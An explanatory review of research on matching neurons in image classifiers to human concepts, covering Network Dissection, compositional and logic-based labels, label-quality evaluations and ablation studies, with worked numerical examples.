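# Using human concepts to find, edit and retrain neurons in neural classifiers

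## What it means for a neuron to detect a concept and to drive a class

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bedroom", "ski resort" or "library". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn millions of numerical weights from labelled examples. Because no programmer chose these weights, it is hard to say why a given photograph was classified as "bedroom". One line of research compares the network's internal parts with concepts that people have words for, such as "bed" or "snow". If a part responds to beds, researchers label it "bed". They may then use the label to explain a prediction, or to find the part to change when the prediction is wrong. Most of the founding experiments date from 2017 to 2024 and used convolutional networks, a type designed for images. Work from 2025 and 2026 includes stricter tests of the labels and of what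 they explain.

### From image to class

The basic element of a network is the neuron, also called a unit. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes it as a weighted sum of inputs and an activation function that transforms the sum. A common activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the right answers and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

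In a convolutional network, a neuron is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so its output is a map of activations showing where the filter responded. People can mark where a bed appears in a photograph and overlay that region on the activation map.

The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the last of them has a special place. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that average each filter's final map into a single number and then compute a score for every class:

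score of class c = (w₁ × F₁) + (w₂ × F₂) + … , one term for each neuron

Here F₁ is the averaged activation of neuron 1, and w₁ is the weight that connects neuron 1 to class c. The score is the class's logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

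The last hidden layer is the only layer where a neuron's contribution to a class is simply its activation times its weight for that class. Activations in earlier layers pass through more layers, which can amplify them or cancel them out. This is also true of the last convolutional layer in older networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16, which have fully connected layers between it and the logits. To learn what a neuron in one of these earlier layers does, researchers have to change it and run the network again.

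### Concepts and the datasets that mark them

In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and mark in an input, such as an object, a part of an object, a material or a colour. Comparing a network with concepts requires a concept set, which is a fixed list of concepts, and concept annotations, which mark the images or pixels that contain each concept.

*Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (Guan, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) describes a photograph of a bedroom that a classifier mistook for a utility room. Annotators had marked objects in the photograph, such as the wall, a lamp, an armchair and the bed. The paper's explanation is that the concepts found in the network's response included the armchair, floor and wall but not the bed. It calls "bed" a core concept of "bedroom" because a bed is part of what defines a bedroom. The explanation is sensible,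 but the annotations alone cannot establish that the bed's absence from the network's response caused the mistake.

Many such marks come from ADE20K, a collection of about 25,000 images of everyday scenes. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how a single expert outlined and named every object, and often its parts and their parts, such as the knob on a door that may itself be part of a cabinet. An average image contains 19.5 objects from 10.5 classes. The dataset's page at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory now lists 25,574 training images and 2,000 validation images. It also gives the example of a "door", which can be an object in a room or a part of a car and looks different in each case.

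Even careful annotation is noisy. When the same expert labeled 61 of the images again six months later, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The mismatches came in fairly equal parts from differently drawn outlines, different names, and objects missed in one round. For example, one region was labeled "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. A neuron whose activations don't match the labels may therefore be responding to something real that the annotator named differently.

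*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) merged ADE20K with four other datasets to create Broden, which has 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. One pixel can carry several labels. If a source dataset marks a pixel as the left front leg of a cat, and the cat is black, Broden lists the pixel under "cat", "leg" and "black". The paper's method, Network Dissection, labels each neuron with the concept whose marked regions best overlap the regions where the neuron is most active. The method can only assign concepts that are in Broden, so a neuron that responds to the corner of a room, the paper's example, gets no suitable label.

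### Three claims behind one label

Someone who calls a neuron a "bed" neuron may be claiming any of the following:

1. Detection: the neuron is active where a bed is present.
2. Influence: changing the neuron's activation changes the "bedroom" logit.
3. Mediation: the bed changes the "bedroom" logit by way of the neuron.

Papers and users often slide from detection to mediation without noticing. Only mediation makes the label a causal explanation of the prediction.

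A neuron that detects a concept well does not necessarily drive a class. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, with no label for airplanes. One neuron responded to airplanes anyway. A threshold on its activation separated airliners and warplanes from the other classes of ImageNet, a dataset of labelled objects, with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups). This is good evidence that the neuron detects airplanes, but it doesn't show whether the network's score for "runway" depends on the neuron. Bau and colleagues went on to switch neurons off to test for this kind of dependence.

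A neuron can strongly affect a class score without detecting a human concept. For example, it may respond to a texture that nobody has a word for. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) separates detection from influence by dividing the network at the neuron. An input-based explanation describes which inputs activate the neuron, and an output-based explanation describes how its activation changes the network's output. The paper's tests cover input-based explanations, which include most existing labels, but it argues that an ideal explanation would describe both, possibly in different words.

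A neuron can detect a concept and influence a class without mediating the concept's effect on that class. For example, a neuron that responds to folded fabric will look like a bed detector in a dataset full of neatly made beds, and it may well raise the "bedroom" score. But it would stop responding to a bed that had been stripped, and it would respond to laundry piled on a table. The label "bed" would therefore fit the dataset but be wrong about what activates the neuron.

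Freiesleben's definition guards against part of this problem. It counts a part of a network as representing a concept only if that part is active together with the concept and if removing or manipulating it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He doubts that individual neurons generally meet this standard. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a bird classifier in which "has red plumage" could be active on every image of a cardinal while "has crest" drives the prediction. The paper uses mediation analysis, a method from fields such as medicine and economics, to measure how much of an effect passes through each concept's representation.

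The input half of mediation, in which the concept activates the neuron, can be tested directly. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing neurons in words, uses an image generator to remove only the labelled object from a photograph, then compares the neuron's activation before and after. A large drop supports the label, provided that the generator left the rest of the scene unchanged. The neuron's effect on the class has to be measured separately.

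### Two neurons in the last hidden layer

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a classifier processes a photograph of a bedroom. Its last hidden layer contains a neuron labelled "bed", a neuron with no label, and other neurons that together add 1.5 to the "bedroom" logit.

| | Activation | Weight to "bedroom" | Contribution to logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bed" neuron | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
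| Unlabelled neuron | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| All other neurons | | | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 2.6 |

Suppose that the only other class is "utility room", with a logit of 2.0, and that neither neuron affects that logit. The classifier predicts "bedroom" with a probability of 65%. Switching off the "bed" neuron lowers the "bedroom" logit to 2.4 and the probability to 60%, so the prediction does not change. Switching off only the unlabelled neuron lowers the logit to 1.7 and the probability to 43%, so the prediction changes to "utility room". The unlabelled neuron has more effect on this prediction even though the "bed" neuron is four times as active, so a person who relied only on the labels would choose the wrong neuron to edit.

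A neuron can contribute a lot to one logit without affecting the class probabilities. If the unlabelled neuron also had a weight of 1.8 to "utility room", removing it would lower both logits by 0.9. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities would not change.

Removing a neuron also does not show how the bed affects the prediction. Measuring that requires removing the bed from the photograph. If this lowers the "bed" neuron's activation from 2.0 to 0.4, the class score falls by 1.6 × 0.1, or 0.16, through that neuron. If the unlabelled neuron's activation also falls, from 0.5 to 0.1, the score falls by a further 0.4 × 1.8, or 0.72. The bed then matters a good deal to the prediction, mostly through the unlabelled neuron. If the unlabelled neuron instead stays at 0.5, its influence in this photograph does not depend on the bed. Switching off the unlabelled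 neuron lowers the score by 0.9 in both cases, so ablation alone cannot distinguish them.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues used the same product to explain predictions. They trained a simple linear classifier on a network's activations, ranked the neurons by activation times weight, and displayed the labels of the top ones. For a photograph classified as "fishing", these were "person", "tree", "river" and "water". When a picture of gardening was misclassified as "cutting vegetables", one of the top neurons was a table detector that had responded to the ground. This ranking is better than a list of active neurons because it counts only what contributes to the class score, but it still assumes that the labels are correct.

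Some labelled neurons in real networks have a stronger effect than the invented one, so the effect has to be measured case by case. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off a single bed-selective neuron in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "bedroom" fell by 15 points and on "youth hostel" by 23.

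### What people want from the labels

Much of the interest is practical, because classifiers often rely on spurious features, cues that happen to accompany a class. In an example that Freiesleben cites, a network may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the training photographs showed wolves in snow and huskies on grass, the classifier will tend to misclassify huskies in snow and wolves on grass. If a "snow" neuron carried this shortcut, an engineer could weaken that neuron and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The label would then serve as a control handle, something people can rely on to change the network's behaviour in an intended way.

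The other use is checking explanations against behaviour. Rountree and colleagues argue that developers need explanations to troubleshoot, testers need them to verify, and users need them to understand, in settings such as aviation and medical imaging. An explanation that only sounds right can do harm in these settings because people may stop investigating too soon.

Both uses require changing something and watching the result. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes techniques that only observe activations, and so suggest hypotheses, from interventions that test them. The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches a neuron off, usually by setting its output to zero. Variants substitute the neuron's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on a different image. The choice affects the result.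 If the "bed" neuron above averages 0.3, substituting that average removes 0.17 from the logit, while setting the output to zero removes 0.2. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are a bigger problem. Switching off a neuron that responds to both beds and snow disturbs both, so the effect cannot be attributed to either concept alone.

Retraining uses concept information to change the network's weights, either by training it further or by training it from scratch. It can change every weight, so a gain in accuracy may not come from the labelled neurons. A direct edit changes chosen weights, activations or logits without further training. For example, raising the "bed" neuron's weight for "bedroom" from 0.1 to 0.6 raises its contribution from 0.2 to 1.2. This also pushes every other image with a bed towards "bedroom", such as images of hospital wards and furniture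 shops.

Studies differ in which of the three claims they can support. Matching studies compare activations with annotations and can show detection. Removal studies ablate neurons and can show influence, especially when they compare the damage with that from ablating randomly chosen neurons. Retraining studies can show that concept information helps a classifier, but attributing the gain to the concepts requires a comparison with the same training without them. Direct editing tests whether a labelled part can be used to control the network, and what else changes when it is edited. Causal tests vary the concept, in the image or in the network's representation of it, and trace the effect to the class score, which is necessary to show mediation. Stress tests look for conditions, such as new data or a deliberately manipulated network, in which a label or edit that seemed sound stops working.

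## How neurons are matched to human concepts, and what a match shows

A match between a neuron's activations and concept annotations can show at most that the neuron detects the concept, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the match is made.

### Network Dissection step by step

The standard procedure comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It measures how well each neuron's activations outline each of the 1,197 concepts in Broden:

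1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the neuron's threshold, the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotated image, filling in the values between the original positions by interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels above the threshold as active and the rest as inactive.
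5. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the active region with every concept.
6. Label the neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that the IoU is above 4%.

In symbols, M(x) is the neuron's active region in image x and L(x) is the region that annotators marked with the concept:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The sums run over the whole dataset, so each neuron has one score per concept rather than one per image. They exclude images with no labels in the concept's category, because such an image may contain, for example, a texture that nobody annotated.

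In a later version from 2020, Bau and colleagues raised the active share from 0.5% to 1%. They also replaced the human annotations with a segmentation model, a network that outlines concepts automatically. This let them test 1,825 concepts, but the segmentation model's errors affect the labels.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has 10 million pixels. At the 1% threshold, 100,000 of them are active for a given neuron.

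| Concept | Pixels with the concept | Overlap with active pixels | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 400,000 | 60,000 | 440,000 | 13.6% |
| Pillow | 80,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 20.0% |
| Lamp | 50,000 | 2,000 | 148,000 | 1.4% |

The neuron receives the label "pillow", although twice as many of its active pixels lie on beds. It misses most of the bed area, which lowers its IoU with "bed".

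### Why the scores are low

Real scores are mostly lower than these. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, applied the procedure to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The best concept for each neuron had an average IoU of only 5.9%. The 2017 paper defends its 4% cut-off by reporting that other cut-offs change how many neurons count as detectors but not how networks rank. That is a good reason to use the cut-off for comparing networks, but it gives little reason to trust the label of a particular neuron.

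A neuron with a low IoU can still detect its concept well. The airplane neuron that separated airplane images from others with 85.6% balanced accuracy had an IoU of 9.0% with airplanes. One explanation is that the accuracy test needs only one strong activation somewhere in the image, while IoU depends on how closely the activated region matches the airplane's whole outline. A neuron that responded only to tail fins could therefore have high accuracy and a low IoU.

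The fixed threshold also limits the score. In the invented example, beds cover four times as many pixels as the neuron's active region. Even if every active pixel lay on a bed, the IoU would be only 25%, or 12.5% at the 0.5% threshold. Concepts that cover more pixels, such as walls and sky, have even lower maximum scores.

With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, a neuron might match one by chance. Bau and colleagues tested a version of this possibility in 2017 by rotating the 256 neurons of a layer, which replaces each neuron with a random weighted mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network can undo it exactly, but it reduced the number of distinct concepts matched by 80%. Individual neurons therefore match human concepts much more often than random mixtures of the same neurons do.

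They also showed people the 15 image patches that activated each neuron most strongly. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, people could agree on a description for 194 of 256 neurons. For these neurons, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers respond to.

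### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A single concept may be too crude to describe a neuron, so Mu and Andreas searched for logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", whose combined region best overlaps the neuron's active region. They used beam search because trying every formula would take too long. The search starts with the best single concepts, then repeatedly adds one concept to each of the ten best formulas and keeps the ten best results.

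With formulas of up to ten concepts, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. For example, Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The formula "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" raised this to 0.12, and a ten-concept formula raised it to 0.17 by adding baseball fields and tennis courts and excluding football fields. The neuron seems to respond to most sports fields, and "bullring" was the single concept in the set that matched it best.

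A longer formula can fit a neuron's activations more easily, so a higher IoU does not by itself show that the formula is meaningful. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic. Even for the meaningful neurons, the formula could be misleading. The images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" had vertical rails in common, but Broden does not label rails, so the formula looks like a random list.

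The paper also tested whether a network is more accurate when neurons with better-fitting labels are active. For each neuron, it measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated that neuron. In the scene classifier, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU (r = 0.31). The correlation was negative (r = −0.60) in a network for language inference, which decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Some of the neurons with the best-fitting labels in this network followed crude rules about words. For example, one activated when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the network's prediction towards "contradiction".

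Such rules are easy to describe because they are too simple for the task, so a good label can describe a shortcut as easily as a sound feature. These are correlations across neurons, so they do not show that any neuron raised or lowered accuracy.

### Labels without outlined objects

Outlining objects takes a lot of work, and several later methods avoid it. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a word fits an image. Given a list of words and a set of unannotated images, CLIP-Dissect labels each neuron with the word whose CLIP scores across the images best match the neuron's activations. This allows a much wider vocabulary, but CLIP's mistakes carry over into the labels.

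Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, took a different route called concept induction, which uses formal logic. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of scene and examined the 64 neurons of a layer near the output. For each neuron, the positive set contains the images that produce at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negative set contains those that produce at most 20%. A reasoning program then searches a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia for a description that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. It uses the names of the objects in each image but not their outlines. The program ranks descriptions by coverage:

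coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that do not fit) / all images in both sets

A label's coverage was a poor predictor of whether new images matching the label would activate the neuron. The negative set is larger, so a description that fits hardly any image can still score well. One neuron's label, "paper towels, jar", had a coverage of 99.9%, but none of the 87 new images that Dalal and colleagues retrieved for it activated the neuron.

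The second half of their method therefore tests each label as a hypothesis. They search Google Images for the label, run the results through the network and count the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images activate the neuron. They confirmed 20 labels from concept induction, 8 from CLIP-Dissect and 27 from GPT-4, a language model that received only lists of the objects in the images. GPT-4's lead is less impressive than it looks, because many of its labels, such as "bathroom" and "living room", are names of classes that the network had learned to predict. A neuron near the output that responds to bathrooms may reveal little about how the network recognises one.

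*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) repeated the procedure with another dataset and network, and confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons. Of these, 29 also passed a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether images of the labelled concept tend to activate the neuron more than images retrieved for other labels. Here too, eight of the confirmed labels were "snowy mountain" or "skyscraper", which are both classes in the training data.

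A neuron can pass the test and still be an unreliable detector. The "fence" neuron passed, and it responded to all the fence images set aside for the test, but also to 79% of the images retrieved for other labels. If half the images in a collection showed fences, only 56% of the images that activated this neuron would show one. The "crosswalk" neuron responded to 95% of crosswalk images and 23% of the others, so the equivalent figure for crosswalks would be 81%.

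### Testing for chance and for specialisation

A neuron can be strongly associated with a concept without being specialised for it. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, separate the two with a pair of measures:

saliency of neuron i for concept j = normalised mutual information between the neuron's activations and the concept's labels

selectivity of neuron i for concept j = saliency for j / sum of the neuron's saliencies for all concepts

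Mutual information measures how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. It is zero if the activation and the concept are unrelated, and unlike a correlation it also captures nonlinear relationships. To check whether a score could be due to chance, the tool shuffles the concept labels among the samples many times and counts how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data. It also corrects for the large number of neurons and concepts tested.

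Knauer and colleagues used TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, as their test case. They gave it records from a hospital emergency department and used diagnosis codes as concepts. Fewer than 1% of its neurons were significantly salient and selective for any of these codes. The correction for multiple tests is strict, so it may have missed some real associations. Still, the result contrasts usefully with a fixed cut-off such as 4%, which is set without estimating what chance alone would produce.

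Selectivity depends heavily on the concept set, as the paper points out. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.10 for one diagnosis and 0.02 for every other. In the study's broadest set, which has 24 concepts, its selectivity for that diagnosis would be 0.10/0.56, or 18%. In the most detailed set, which has 354 concepts, the same neuron's selectivity would be 0.10/7.16, or 1.4%.

### Weaker activations

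Network Dissection discards at least 99% of a neuron's activations. This matters because weaker activations often don't match the same concept as the strongest ones. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the three-concept formula that best matched each range.

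Some neurons became more specific as activation rose, such as one that responded to streets in every activation range but in increasingly particular settings. Another neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons over the full range of activations, they judged about 85% to be polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among the strongest activations. Both figures depend on human judgement about which concepts are related, so the gap between them is approximate.

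The study also shows that a high IoU score can be misleading. The lowest activation range had the highest average score, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range, but 93% of the labels in the lowest range were generic formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula in untrained networks, where activations are essentially random. Large, common concepts can overlap with a large active region even when the neuron detects nothing. IoU scores from different activation ranges are therefore not comparable without an untrained network as a baseline.

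### Neurons that respond to absent concepts

Some neurons become more active when a concept is missing. Under the causal definition in *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A neuron can do this if it has a negative connection to a neuron that detects the concept, and a separate source of positive activation.

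A tiny network that classifies images by whether they contain a green pixel illustrates the mechanism. Its output for "no green pixel" received positive input from red and blue pixels and negative input from green ones. The images that activate this output most strongly show red and blue pixels, so examining only strong activations would miss the role of green.

For larger networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues tested the effect by inserting patches. They took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in the final layer before the classifier's output and pasted a small patch into a random corner. Some patches were random, and others came from the images that activated the neuron least. The average activations were as follows:

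| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The random patches are a control, because any pasted square makes an image look unusual. They lowered the activation slightly, while the least activating patches lowered it by about two thirds in VGG-19 and by more than 80% in ResNet-50. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, which is a transformer rather than a convolutional network.

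A NOT in a compositional label does not identify this kind of suppression. In VGG-19, patches showing the concept that Mu and Andreas's method had placed after NOT produced an average activation of 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same neurons. The method builds its formulas from overlap, so "water AND NOT blue" means that the neuron's active regions in the annotated images overlap with water and rarely with blue. That overlap is the same whether blue suppresses the neuron or has no effect on it.

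Absent concepts seem most useful for telling similar classes apart. In one example, a neuron that mattered for recognising border collies responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Such examples are only illustrative. The patch test is stronger evidence because it changes the image and measures the neuron's response, but it does not measure the effect on the class score.

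### How accurate the labels are

For years, researchers mostly checked labels by showing people a neuron's most strongly activating images and asking whether the label fitted. Oikarinen and colleagues showed in 2025 why this is not enough. They imagine a neuron that responds to pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. All three strongly activating images show pets. They also all show animals, so a rater who sees only these would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". IoU, computed here over images rather than pixels, does distinguish them:

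| Label | Share of active images that fit | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 0.50 |

This example led to two tests for any measure of label quality. One randomly removes half of a correct concept's marks, which makes the label too narrow, and the other adds as many false marks as there are true ones, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures clearly passed: IoU, F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The usual test with top images never detected the added marks.

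IoU, the measure behind Network Dissection, is therefore sound in this respect, but that does not make a score of 5% good. Correlation did better than IoU at picking out the right labels for neurons whose function was already known, probably in part because IoU treats each activation as either active or inactive and ignores its strength.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, then measured correlation with human raters. Marking every image for every label would have cost about $108,000. They brought this down to $720, mainly by choosing the images that would tell them most about each label. They tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet networks. The average correlations between label and activation were:

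| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 |

These correlations are low. At 0.19, the presence of the labelled concept accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Raters made errors on about 13% of images in a pilot test, which probably lowered the correlations somewhat. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models to write their descriptions, did no better than simpler methods. One explanation in the paper is that they concentrate on the strongest activations and produce labels that are too specific.

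Network Dissection did not reach the human study. In the automated test used to choose the finalists, its labels had a correlation of 0.12 on the convolutional network and 0.03 on the transformer, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for the best method. The test put Network Dissection at a disadvantage because Broden lacks the animal species that ImageNet networks have to recognise, and because Network Dissection needs two-dimensional activation maps, which the tested transformer layer did not provide. The paper suggests that Network Dissection might do better on networks trained on scenes.

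Image generators provide another way to check a label, because they can produce as many examples of it as needed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a label by the neuron's average activation on synthetic images of the concept, scaled so that the concept that activates the neuron least scores 0 and the one that activates it most scores 1. This needs few resources, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests of this type favour labels that are too narrow. Synthetic dogs would fully activate the pet neuron, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". *LINE*, which uses a language model and an image generator to refine its labels over several rounds, has a related weakness, because it may refine labels for only one of the concepts that activate a polysemantic neuron.

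### What a match depends on

Different methods can produce very different labels for the same neuron. Dalal and colleagues ran three methods on one network. The table shows the labels for three of its neurons and, for each label, the share of new images that activated the neuron.

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk (89%) | restaurants (32%) | street scene (92%) |
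| 8 | shower stall, cistern (100%) | restaurants (24%) | bathroom (99%) |
| 16 | mountain, bushes (87%) | bathroom (2%) | urban landscape (74%) |

Neurons 1 and 8 each have two labels that pass the 80% test. Neuron 1's labels, "crosswalk" and "street scene", are compatible because most crosswalks are in streets, but they suggest different edits. Someone who wanted the network to rely less on crosswalks would need to know whether neuron 1 responds to the painted stripes or to streets in general. Web images of crosswalks contain both, so they cannot show which one the neuron responds to. Images of crosswalks without the rest of the street, and of streets without crosswalks, would be a better test.

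CLIP-Dissect performed poorly here, although it came second in the human study. That study used different networks, images and measures, so a ranking of methods from one setting may not hold in another.

La Rosa and colleagues found that lowering the threshold also favoured some categories of concept over others. Anyone who reports that a neuron detects a concept should therefore also report the concept set, threshold and images used. Without these, readers can't tell whether a different label comes from a different neuron or a different procedure.

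No choice of these settings will show how the neuron affects the prediction, because Network Dissection uses the input images and the neuron's activations but nothing that comes after the neuron. Replacing all the later weights with random numbers would make the classifier useless but leave every label in the layer unchanged.

### The philosophical objection and a reply

Freiesleben defines representation as being active together with a concept and playing a role in the prediction, and he objects to Network Dissection on both counts. He points out that even the best examples in the 2017 paper had an IoU of only about 30%, and that most neurons in its most interpretable network did not reach 4% with any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any neuron. Up to 37 neurons in one network matched "airplane", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a concept is stored in a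 single neuron. He also notes that overlap cannot show what role a neuron plays in the prediction. He cites Räz, who in 2023 found the evidence for concepts in individual neurons compelling but wanted researchers to combine several methods.

The best reply is to defend a more modest claim, that a matched neuron responds reliably to a concept or its parts. The fixed threshold keeps IoU low even for good detectors, and the airplane neuron did well on images from another dataset. The rotation test shows that the alignment with individual neurons is not an accident. Finding 37 airplane neurons is a problem only for the claim that one neuron holds the whole concept, since each of the 37 could still respond reliably to airplanes or their parts. As evidence that neurons like these affect predictions, Bau and colleagues can cite their removal experiments, in which switching off a few neurons badly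 reduced accuracy on particular classes.

This reply supports the claim that some neurons detect their concepts, but the correlations in the human study are too low to show that labels are reliable in general, even though they come from methods that did better than Network Dissection in the automated test. The reply also agrees with Freiesleben's main point, because the evidence about a neuron's role comes from removing it and not from the match. A label is a reasonable hypothesis about what activates a neuron. Anyone who plans to edit a neuron because of its label should first check the label on new images, including images that lack the concept.

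## What happens when neurons are removed

Switching a neuron off shows whether the network's output depends on it, which comparing activations with annotations cannot show. The result depends on whether researchers look at all classes together or at each class separately, a choice that was central to a dispute in 2018. It also depends on how they pick the neurons. Many of the largest effects in classifiers come from neurons that researchers picked for their effect on the output and labelled only afterwards.

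### Class-selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than neurons that respond to many. They measured class selectivity with an index inspired by neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 2.0 on bedrooms and 0.5 on other scenes has a selectivity of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Selectivity ranges from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one.

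They then set each neuron's activation to zero and measured how much the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, rose on test images. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. Results were similar in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet.

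Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons may even harm a network, and that methods that explain a network through them may be misleading. This fits their other results, which suggest that networks that generalise well depend less on any one neuron. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as more neurons were removed than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

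According to the paper, its result may not apply to concept neurons, because its experiments measured selectivity for classes, not features. A "bed" neuron that is active in bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms would have only moderate class selectivity, however well it detected beds.

Morcos and colleagues also tried replacing activations with their averages, which damaged the CIFAR-10 networks more than setting the activations to zero. This may be because many neurons output zero on most images, so zero is a more typical value for them than their average. Researchers who remove neurons should therefore report which replacement they used.

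### The damage falls on single classes

Zhou and colleagues ran similar experiments later in 2018 but also measured the accuracy on each class. The "bed" neuron described earlier comes from this study. Removing it hardly changed overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points.

Removing a neuron can sharply reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy, because the overall drop is the average of the class drops when every class has the same number of test images. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average by only 23/365, or 0.06 points, and small gains on other classes can offset some of that.

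The "bed" neuron was one of many whose removal hurt a particular class. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer of the same AlexNet, more than half of the neurons each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons in sequence. For each class, they removed the neuron whose loss lowered the class's accuracy the most, then the neuron that lowered it the most further, and so on. Removing five neurons lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference, so the classes were not simply sensitive to losing any five neurons.

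The two papers agree on the facts they both measured. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing highly selective neurons reduces overall accuracy less than removing others. They also found that removing these neurons does more damage to the class most affected. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), a study of individual weights, also distinguishes the two papers by how each measured importance.

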